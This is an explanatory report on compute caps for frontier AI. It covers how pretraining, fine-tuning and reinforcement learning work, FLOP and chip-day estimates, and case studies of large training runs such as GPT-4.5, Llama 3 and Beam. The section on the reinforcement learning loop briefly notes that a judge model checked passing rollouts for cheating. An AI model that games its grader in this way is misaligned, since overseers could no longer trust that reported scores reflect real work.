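# Post-training existing frontier AI models under a cap on pretraining compute

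## Pretraining, post-training and compute caps

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, rely on such a cap. Some of them would let people keep existing models, so a company could continue running a model that it could no longer legally train from scratch.

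A company under a cap on pretraining compute could still train its existing frontier model further. This can make the model much better at mathematics, programming and other work, and it gives the company's engineers practice in running large computations. Whoever designs the cap therefore has to decide how much further training to allow, and may also care how well that training preserves the skills needed to build a new frontier model. Both questions depend on what each stage of training involves.

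### How developers train a language model

The models discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. These networks consist mostly of numbers called weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training a network means adjusting its weights.

In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and a very large collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct tokens high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change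 the loss, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software repeats this step on fresh text until it has processed trillions of tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information about language and the world but only continues text. According to PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), a base model often keeps generating text after a reasonable answer because nothing in its training marked where one speaker ends and another begins.

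Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. A training stage can start from random weights or from a saved copy of an existing model, as AI Engineer's *Pretraining and Midtraining* explains, and post-training always starts from a saved copy. Its mildest form is continued pretraining, in which the developer resumes next-token training on new data, such as a large body of code, or documents newer than the original data. The loss function and the software stay the same.

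Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with good answers. As in pretraining, the network predicts each next token, but the software counts only the loss on the answer, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The two methods are similar enough that Megatron, a widely used training platform, runs both with the same data loader and trainer code. According to PyTorch, fine-tuning uses at most a few million examples, or a few billion tokens, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

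Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it an example answer to copy. The model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. For a programming task, the grader may just run a set of tests. The software then changes the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. One score for a whole attempt provides far less information than a known correct token at every position, so RL needs a great many attempts. The model must also write each attempt one token at a time, which is slower and more expensive than processing a finished text in a single pass. However, RL can reach a higher level of performance than copying. A chess program that copies a champion's moves can at best equal the champion, while one rewarded for winning can surpass the champion, as long as the grader can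 tell a win from a loss. Developers make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, largely with RL.

Until recently, post-training used so little compute that a cap could ignore it without much consequence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques for reasoning models that made much more post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it assumes cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the newer techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would have given the same performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. Counting only pretraining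 would now leave out a real source of capability.

### FLOP, chips and chip-days

The unit for counting training computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers on a chip. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pretraining run. Each token needs about two operations for every weight it passes through, one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation needs about four more. So

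training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

A network with 500 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × (5×10^11) × (1.7×10^13), or about 5×10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same network on 3 billion tokens takes about 9×10^21, more than 5,000 times less. (In many recent models each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those count.)

We can convert a training run's FLOP into time on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that saves time, is about 2×10^15 FLOP a second. Training runs don't reach this peak because chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting for one another. If we assume they reach half of it, one H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 8.6×10^19 FLOP a day. Dividing a run's total FLOP by that daily figure gives its size in H100-days.

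| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-days | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 116 | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 | 1,160 | 72 days | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | 11,600 | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | 116,000 | 20 years | 12 days |
| 5×10^25 | 580,000 | 99 years | 58 days |
| 10^26 | 1,160,000 | 198 years | 116 days |

The H100-days in the table are best read as minimums, because this conversion overstates how fast the chips run in practice. In a cost calculation for the H800, a close relative of the H100, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which has half the peak speed of 8-bit. It also assumes that a run achieves 15 to 35 percent of the 16-bit peak in pretraining and only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At those rates, a pretraining run would need roughly three to seven times the H100-days in the table, and a reinforcement learning run five to twenty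 times.

Developers spread large runs over thousands of chips partly because a single H100 would need nearly 1,600 years to perform 5×10^25 FLOP. Large models also need more memory than one chip has. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill more than a dozen chips.

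Pretraining is usually synchronous. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and computes a change to the weights. The groups then exchange and average their results, and all apply the same update before the next step begins. A slow chip delays all the others, and a broken one can stop the run. Much of the difficulty of a frontier pretraining run is keeping thousands of chips in step for weeks. Running a finished model is far easier. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

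That gap is a large part of the case for regulating training. A government has a much better chance of finding and watching the few places with tens of thousands of AI chips than every place with a handful.

### What a cap counts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a compute threshold as a quantity of compute above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible. A law can state it as total FLOP, which measures the size of a training run, or as FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a group of chips. A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough, so some proposals set both kinds of threshold. Of the eight proposals the paper compares, four would make training illegal above a set total, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

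A regulator would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody knows that until someone has trained it. This is the main argument for FLOP thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, with arithmetic like that above, and so know whether the run is legal. Inspectors who monitor chips can check the total from outside. FLOP also tracks cost closely and capability roughly.

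FLOP is a rough measure of capability, which is a concern for any cap. Better algorithms and data produce a more capable model from the same FLOP, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A fixed cap therefore loosens over time unless progress in algorithms also slows, which is why MIRI and others would restrict research too. MIRI also concedes that the rules for counting FLOP have gaps, and that researchers understand the effect of compute much less well in post-training than in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that a FLOP used for reasoning training does not produce the same gain as one used for pretraining.

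Checking compliance through chip use is still mostly a plan. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to tell whether a developer has avoided a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

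Even if inspectors can check a cap in FLOP, its effect on an existing model depends on which FLOP it covers. In the hypothetical example used here, the owner of model M pretrained it with 5×10^25 FLOP before the cap took effect and has kept the weights, which makes M a retained model. M is large but not extraordinary, since MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Below, *A* is the FLOP used to pretrain a model, *B* is the FLOP used in all its later training, and *C* is the cap.

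A pretraining-only rule requires *A* ≤ *C* and does not limit *B*. The owner of Model M finished pretraining before the cap existed, so the rule does not affect M. The owner could use another 5×10^25 FLOP, or ten times that, for reinforcement learning. Drafters of such a rule must specify whether continued pretraining counts toward *A* or *B*, since it uses the same loss and software as pretraining. If pretraining means only the first training from random weights, as it does here, continued pretraining counts toward *B* and is not capped.

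A total-compute rule requires *A* + *B* ≤ *C*. The 5×10^25 FLOP already used to train Model M count toward the cap, and the owner may use only what is left. With a cap of 10^26, that is another 5×10^25 FLOP, or about 580,000 H100-days. With a cap at or below 5×10^25, the owner may keep using M but may not train it further, unless the law exempts FLOP used before it came into force. Oddly, a smaller retained model leaves its owner more room for further training than a larger one does.

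A separate post-training cap limits *B*, say to *B* ≤ *D*, in addition to any limit on new models. The size of the original pretraining doesn't affect the allowance, so the owner of Model M gets as much as the owner of a model a tenth as large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the only one of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten that sets a value for *D*, 10^23 FLOP.

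### Why engineering skill matters to a halt

The choice of rule also determines how much practice engineers get, which matters because a halt may end, by decision or by breach. How quickly a country or company could then resume frontier training depends on its chips and algorithms, and partly on whether it still has teams who can do the work. Some of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. When MIRI announced its draft agreement, it put the number of people with relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. Preserving these skills may help a halt last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that it holds only while each can respond in time to a secret advance by the other, which in the model means restarting its own development. A country whose teams had lost the skills would respond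 late. The argument for letting the skills lapse is that this could lengthen breakout time, the time an actor needs to succeed at forbidden development once it starts in earnest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, treats a longer breakout time as a goal and human expertise as one possible lever, and MIRI wants its agreement to ensure that a state that withdraws does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar worry that chips stockpiled during a pause would make any breakdown more explosive. These arguments mostly concern chips and algorithms, and Gan's model includes compute, capability and safety knowledge but not staff, so how much a loss of skill would slow a restart is still a guess.

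## What a pretraining run demands: GPT-4.5, Llama 3 and recent open models

Frontier companies publish little about how they pretrain their models, but there are a few first-hand accounts. OpenAI recorded a discussion with the people who built GPT-4.5, Meta wrote a long paper about Llama 3, and several smaller developers publish details of their runs along with the finished weights. We can use these accounts to list the skills that pretraining uses, which people might lose during a halt.

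### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed its pretraining run on camera with three of the people behind it: Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who researches data efficiency. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, both reproduce parts of the discussion.

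OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project about two years before the discussion, knowing that a large new cluster of chips was coming. The team worked for about a year before training started. It aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and one participant recalled that the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

Before the main run, the GPT-4.5 team did several very large trial runs, which it called de-risking runs. According to a second-hand account in *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new features one at a time, checking that each still helped as the scale grew. These checks matter because a change that improves a small model can do nothing for a large one, or make it worse.

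The GPT-4.5 run needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the engineers had to train across several clusters and change the software they had used for GPT-4. Hardware failures were frequent at first. Failure rates on a new generation of chips are "quite significant earlier in the run", as one of the builders put it, and drop as engineers learn what goes wrong. OpenAI almost always starts a run with some problems unsolved, because waiting for every fix would delay it unreasonably. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, the projected time to completion was about two years, and fixes made along the way brought it down to an acceptable length.

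One of those fixes was for a software bug that took a long time to find. The run kept crashing once every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to be easy to dismiss. The team listed possible causes and voted on them, and the real cause got the fewest votes. It was the summation function in PyTorch, an open-source library that much AI software uses. OpenAI does most of the heavy calculation with its own code and uses PyTorch for rare operations where speed matters little. The function had a fault in a branch of code that few other users reach. According to Hamamoto, certain data made it access the wrong part of the chip's memory. Once an engineer corrected the line, several other faults with apparently unrelated symptoms also disappeared.

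After the run started, the team spent much of its time watching loss curves and other measurements. OpenAI has built tools that help engineers tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a mistake in their own code, but people still have to decide whether an odd reading matters. One of the builders guessed that things that looked very bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

### Llama 3 405B

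Meta's older and far more detailed account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes pretraining a model with 405 billion weights, using 3.8×10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s. Frontier developers have since gone well beyond this scale, but it is close to that of the hypothetical Model M.

A run of this size is too expensive to repeat, so Meta first trained many small models to decide how large the final one should be. These had between 40 million and 16 billion weights and were trained on budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Meta found the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a curve, called a scaling law, in which the best number of training tokens grows with compute raised to the power of about 0.53. Under this law, a developer with 100 times as much compute should use about 11 times as much text and a model about 9 times as large. For a budget 3,800 times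 that of the biggest test, the curve gave an optimum of 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion weights. Meta also used the small models to forecast the large model's score on a benchmark of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

Engineers could still practise much of this under a compute cap. The largest test run used 10^22 FLOP, one hundredth of the lowest limit on total training compute among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Engineers could keep fitting scaling laws, but they could not check their forecasts against a frontier-sized run.

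Data preparation uses small models too. Meta filtered its web text to remove duplicates, adult sites and low-quality pages, partly with classifiers trained on pages that Llama 2 had labelled for quality. To choose the mix of text, it trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. The final mixture was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent non-English text. To judge a small specialised dataset, Meta took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and finished its training on 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset. It kept adjusting the mixture during the main run, adding mathematics and more recent web pages and cutting back sources that turned out to be poor.

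Meta made only small changes to a standard architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers and the calculations in them. It credited most of its gains to better data and larger scale.

Meta split the work over its chips in four ways. Tensor parallelism divides each large table of weights among several chips, so that each does part of every multiplication. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the network to different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism runs many copies of the model, each on different text. Context parallelism, which Meta needed only for its longest texts, splits a single sequence among chips.

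In the main configuration, 8 chips shared each table of weights, 16 such groups held successive layers, and 128 copies ran side by side, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Sharing a table between chips (tensor parallelism) needs the most bandwidth and the least delay, so Meta kept each group of 8 inside a single server, where the chips have fast direct links. The 128 copies tolerate delay better, so they could be further apart in the building.

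Together, the copies processed about 16 million tokens per step. Meta reached about 4×10^14 FLOP per second on each chip, or 41 percent of the peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a step takes about six seconds and the whole run about 67 days if nothing breaks.

Hardware failures often interrupted training, however. Because the training was synchronous, one failed chip could force the entire job to restart. In one 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times, about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of those stops to do maintenance or change settings, and it attributed about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

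| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number in 54 days |
|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 |
| Memory attached to the chip | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| All other causes | 78 |

To recover from these stops, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue. After a fault, it drops the broken machine and resumes from the latest checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce lost work, but the chips pause during each save, and thousands of chips write to storage at once. Meta shortened both saving and restarting, and its chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Automation handled nearly every fault, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Much of this skill is therefore in software, which a company can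 keep through a halt.

Slow chips are harder to deal with than failed ones because the delay they cause often looks like a network problem. Meta's engineers built tools that pick out the most suspicious connections so they could inspect those first. They also found that training ran 1 to 2 percent slower at some times of day because midday heat made the chips lower their speed. When all the chips paused or restarted together, the data center's power draw fell or jumped by tens of megawatts.

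Faults become more frequent as a job grows. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare servers kept ready to replace broken ones. According to *TrainMover* (2024), a job on 1,024 chips at Meta ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 2.7 hours for Llama 3. Practice lowers the failure rate, though. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine a day, roughly the same as Llama 3 had on half as many chips. Useful training time rose to between 95 and 97 percent.

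### Arcee Trinity Large

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by Arcee AI, an American company with fewer staff and less hardware than Meta, and two partners. Prime Intellect managed the chips and DatologyAI prepared the data. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, but each token passes through only 13 billion of them. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, so the rule of thumb gives about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Llama 3's total.

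The developers first trained two smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion weights, to test the data, architecture, training settings and cluster software. They called this a scaling ladder. It served much the same purpose as OpenAI's trial runs, and it also produced two usable models.

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to four of them. This design saves a lot of computation, but it adds a way for training to fail. If the router sends too many tokens to some experts, the others receive few and learn little. An expert that receives almost none stops learning and is called a dead expert.

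The router was unstable in the first attempts at the large model, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the method that balances the load. In the standard method, each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to that expert's score. After every step, the software raises the bias of each expert that received fewer tokens than average and lowers the bias of each that received more, always by the same amount. Because that amount never shrinks, the biases keep jumping back and forth around their ideal values, and the combined effect grows with the number of experts. The team replaced the fixed amount with one that depends on the size of the imbalance:

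change in bias ≈ λ × tanh(2 × (average load − this expert's load) / average load)

Here λ is a small constant, and tanh is a function that roughly equals its input when the input is small and never exceeds 1. An expert with 10 percent fewer tokens than average now gets about a fifth of the largest possible correction, where the old method would have given it the full amount. The team also averaged corrections over several steps to smooth out noise. Trinity Large finished without a loss spike, but this was one of several measures to steady the run, so its separate effect isn't clear.

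Data also caused problems. During early training runs, the team discovered that one rule in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could take minutes to process a document containing a very long string of digits. The software also originally fed documents in one after another, so a long document could fill a whole group of sequences and skew that training step towards one subject. The team wrote a new loader that keeps thousands of partly read documents open and picks among them at random. It worked so well in small tests that they installed it in the main run before the final phase of training. The difference between the worst group's loss and the average then fell by a factor of about four, but the mixture of text changed at the same time, so the loader may not account for the whole drop.

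Trinity Large was also among the first large runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, and it had the kind of early failures that OpenAI's engineers described. Chips failed intermittently, though new firmware gradually reduced the problem. An early test version of PyTorch did not fully support the B300 and later ones ran more slowly, so Trinity's engineers tried different versions until they found one that worked well. They kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step.

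### Finding faults from the loss curve

Many of the faults above stop the job, so engineers know about them. Others corrupt training without stopping it, and often the only sign is an odd shape in the loss curve, the graph of the loss over the run.

The most common warning is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a curve that should fall smoothly. *K2-V2* (2025), a successor to the K2 model trained on 480 chips, counts spikes by measuring how far the current loss lies from the median over the most recent 1 percent of the run, relative to how much the loss normally varies. A score above five counts as a spike. The great majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The team let the run continue after one narrow spike, but after a cluster of wide ones they rolled the model back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training. The same test also found spikes late in training in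 the runs for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a newer family whose largest member has 375 billion weights, so engineers need to keep watching even after a calm first half.

Finding the cause of a spike takes investigation, though the pattern of the spikes sometimes reveals it. The code-focused model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) had two spikes at the start of its run, which its developers traced to faulty text, including sequences that repeated a single token throughout. Its loss also dipped briefly at regular intervals, 16 times in each phase of training. The developers had divided each phase's data into 16 equal parts and sorted the text in a way that put duplicates next to one another, so a run of duplicates came up at about the same point in every part. The loss fell there because repeated text is easy to predict. The developers judged the dips harmless and continued training.

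Other faults come from rounding. Chips round numbers to save time, and the errors can build up over a million steps. Meta looked for such errors in Llama 3 by running the same training with the model split across the chips in different ways. The loss should be nearly the same each time, so a difference suggested a numerical fault. Meta found and fixed several faults this way, partly by adding up the gradients (the changes to the weights that backpropagation calculates) in more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

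*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) traces one of the main instabilities in training its mixture-of-experts model to Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into weight updates. One of Muon's calculations is sensitive to rounding and sometimes diverged in low-precision arithmetic. The paper also reports that some experts stopped contributing while the router's statistics still looked healthy, so the team had to monitor the experts themselves. With fixes for these problems, the full run had only one loss spike.

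Sometimes a chip calculates wrongly without reporting an error. In the 32,000-chip job described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, this and similar numerical problems interrupted training 37 times. Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines. Automation handled many of the job's other failures, but the numerical problems often needed people to investigate them, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. Of the skills described here, diagnosing these problems probably depends most on experience and would be the hardest to preserve in documents or code.

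### Repeating a known run and scaling to a new size

The accounts so far mix two jobs of very different difficulty: training a model larger than any the team has trained before, and repeating a run that someone has already completed.

OpenAI's builders thought repeating a training run was far easier than doing it the first time. Paino estimated that retraining GPT-4 from scratch would take perhaps five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. By comparison, hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5. Paino pointed to GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's calibre, which a much smaller team trained using what OpenAI learned from the GPT-4.5 project. Selsam added that just knowing someone else has done something makes it much easier.

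Paino's estimate was off the cuff and covered only the training run itself, at a company that already had the software, the clusters and the people to maintain them. Five to ten people starting without these would not get far. Still, Arcee's experience also suggests that a small team can train a large model. The first page of its report lists 23 people and a team from DatologyAI, who trained a model with 400 billion weights and borrowed much of its design from published work.

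Even a company with ample chips and recent practice on the same family of models can run into problems it cannot fully explain when it trains a larger one. Nvidia trained two smaller Nemotron 3 models, Nano and Super, before Ultra, the largest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that training became unstable at the new size. The first sign was that an auxiliary loss, which measures how well the model predicts tokens further ahead, began to spike before the main loss did. The size of the signals in the early layers started to rise after about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked sharply at around 11 trillion, which had not happened in Super. The engineers also saw tokens spread unevenly over the experts, but they never found a definite cause for the instability. They eventually cut the planned training text to 20 trillion tokens and ended the run there.

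Scaling up went smoothly for Llama 3 405B. It was much larger than Meta's earlier models, but Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct a diverging loss. The model's conservative architecture probably helped. GPT-4.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra still show that scaling up can cause problems, and that small runs can't rule them out.

After a halt, a team would therefore find it much easier to rebuild a model of the old size than to build a larger one. Rebuilding would still be harder than Paino's estimate suggests, because that estimate assumes a team in constant practice. After several years, the team might also face the early failures of a new generation of chips. None of these accounts covers a team that stopped pretraining for years and then started again, so nobody knows how much harder rebuilding would be.

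### A checklist of pretraining skills

The checklist below describes scaling to a new size, which building a new frontier model requires. Repeating a known run uses the same skills, but some of them reduce to copying what worked before, as marked in the notes.

1. Predicting a large run from small ones. Engineers train a series of small models, fit scaling laws to the results, and test new features at increasing sizes before the main run. A team repeating a known run can skip most of this.
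2. Preparing pretraining data. This means collecting, filtering and mixing trillions of tokens, and feeding them to the chips in a well-shuffled order. A team that still has the old dataset can reuse it.
3. Choosing the architecture and training settings. The design has to stay stable for the whole run at a size that nobody on the team has tried. In a repeat, the team copies the design.
4. Splitting the model over thousands of chips. Engineers divide the weights, layers and text to suit the network between the chips, and keep every chip busy. A repeat on the same hardware can reuse the old software, but new chips or a different cluster mean redoing much of the work.
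5. Surviving hardware failure in synchronous training. The job has to detect broken and slow chips, replace them and resume from a checkpoint within minutes, many times a week. Any large run needs this, and the number of faults grows with the number of chips.
6. Finding numerical faults from the loss curve. Engineers have to notice that a run is going wrong, decide whether to continue or roll back, and trace the cause to the data, the code, the arithmetic or a single bad machine. A repeat is easier because the team knows what a healthy curve for that model looks like.

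## Reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model

Under a pretraining-only rule, the owner of a retained model could run reinforcement learning on it at any scale. Several developers described large runs of this kind in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the most useful for comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning, because Reflection did both and the report explains how it ran each.

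Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which each token uses 23.4 billion. Accounts of larger models are less detailed. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* covers runs on GLM-5, which has only 744 billion weights according to the *GLM-5* model page. All of these systems use much the same training loop.

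Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The run used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 22 days, or about 135,000 chip-days. Reinforcement learning used up to 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks, or as many as 294,000 chip-days, but chips do less arithmetic per day in reinforcement learning. If all 10,500 chips ran the whole time at 5 to 20 percent of their 16-bit peak, the range that Epoch AI assumes, reinforcement learning took between 3×10^24 and 1.1×10^25 FLOP, or roughly one to three times as much as pretraining.

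The model was still improving when the run ended. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it solved 35 percent of tasks on the first attempt 79 percent of the way through the run, and 41 percent at the end. Some of the gains carried over to other subjects. Reflection included no web search tasks in the first 83 percent of the run, yet the model's score on a web search test rose from 50 to 58 between the 27 and 83 percent marks.

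### How the loop works

The loop starts with a task. Reflection gathered several million tasks in mathematics, science, programming and other work, and kept nearly a million of the hardest and most reliable. The software has the model attempt each task several times and groups the attempts.

Most of the chips generate rollouts. They are grouped into inference servers, each with its own copy of the model split across its chips. A server caches its earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every new token. Every turn of a rollout should therefore go to the same server, since any other server would have to process the history from the beginning. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning software from RadixArk, reports that this kind of routing kept the cache hit rate at 96 percent.

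In many tasks the model also uses tools. When it writes a command, the software runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and returns the output to the model. A rollout may repeat this hundreds of times. Reflection had to create sandboxes faster than one cluster's control software could handle, so it spread them over more than 20 clusters in four regions.

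When the rollout ends, a grader scores it. In programming tasks, Reflection moved the model's changes to a separate environment and tested them there. A second model, the judge, then checked the passing rollouts for cheating. The reward also penalized length, so the shorter of two correct solutions scored higher.

The trainer, which ran on up to 1,920 chips, collects finished groups into a batch and calculates an update. Reflection used a variant of GRPO, a common method that compares each rollout with others in its group. In its simplest form, the method gives each rollout an advantage:

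advantage = this rollout's reward − average reward of its group

Suppose two of eight attempts pass with a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. The trainer adjusts the weights for each attempt in proportion to its advantage. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the weight update. This is why Reflection looked for tasks that its model could solve some of the time.

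Finally, the new weights go back to the inference servers. Reflection did this after every update. The servers copied the weights directly from the trainer's memory and passed them to one another, and each server checked its copy before using it. According to *WeightBridge* (2026), the trainer and the inference servers split the model over their chips in different ways, so the software has to cut up and convert the tables of weights as it moves them. The transfer can still be quick. In *RobustRL*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sent a model with 235 billion weights in about six seconds over four 200-gigabit links.

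### Why rollouts lag behind the weights

The simplest schedule is to finish all the rollouts, update the weights, and start again, but some rollouts take far longer than others. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, and 2 percent took more than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours, or 30 times the median. Under the simplest schedule, most of the chips would have been idle for those hours.

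Reflection and the other developers of large systems therefore run generation and training at the same time. The servers keep starting new rollouts, and the trainer uses whichever groups have finished. When new weights arrive, rollouts in progress continue under them, so a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model. In Beam's run, the average token was five versions old when the trainer used it.

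Old rollouts are less useful because they show what an earlier model did. A common correction multiplies each token's effect on the update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This works well only while the two models are similar, so systems also limit the lag between them. Miles measures the age of a group of rollouts by its oldest token and can discard groups above a set age. Prime Intellect's software also drops rollouts generated by weights that are too old. Reflection had no hard limit on age. It adjusted the number of rollouts in progress so that finished ones didn't pile up, and it discarded rollouts that ran past a task-specific deadline.

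Discarding the slowest rollouts can lose useful training data. *DORA* (2026) argues that the longest rollouts are often the most valuable for training, since hard problems take more steps. Its system keeps several versions of the weights running side by side so that a long rollout can finish without delaying the rest. In tests, it had up to 2.12 times the throughput of a system that waited for each batch, and the model learned about equally well. Its developers have also used it on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion weights.

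When the weights change in the middle of a rollout, the cache still holds values computed with the old weights, and there is also no agreed way to handle this. The developers of Mellum2 recalculated the cache after every update. Reflection let the model finish its current turn with the old cache and then recalculated the history. Nvidia did not recalculate the cache for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

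### Cluster sizes and step times

The published systems in the table differ greatly in size. Jiang's figure is the minimum hardware needed to hold the model, with rollouts limited to about 4,000 tokens.

| System | Model size (weights) | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | About 10,500 GB300s: up to 1,920 for training and 8,576 for rollouts | Median rollout 12 minutes |
| Prime Intellect, GLM-5 | 744 billion | 28 servers of H200s, about 224 chips | Under 5 minutes a step, with 256 rollouts |
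| Miles, GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 64 GB300s | Median step 4.4 minutes |
| Jiang, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.04 trillion | At least 288 A100s: 256 for training and 32 for rollouts | – |

A pretraining step takes seconds, as in Llama 3's run, while a reinforcement learning step takes minutes or even hours, according to Chen and colleagues. A team therefore makes far fewer updates in a month of reinforcement learning than in a month of pretraining. The longer steps also make it practical to save a checkpoint after every step. In Chen and colleagues' tests, saving paused the trainer for about three seconds.

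Generating rollouts takes most of the compute. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports timings from a small test in which generation and training took turns, with a 32-billion-weight model on 16 chips. Rollouts took 49 percent of each step, or 58 percent when the model reasoned for longer, and the rest went to grading and to updating and sending the weights. When generation and training overlap, their shares of the chips are a better comparison. Reflection assigned between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to inference for each chip in the trainer, so about 80 to 84 percent of its chips were generating rollouts.

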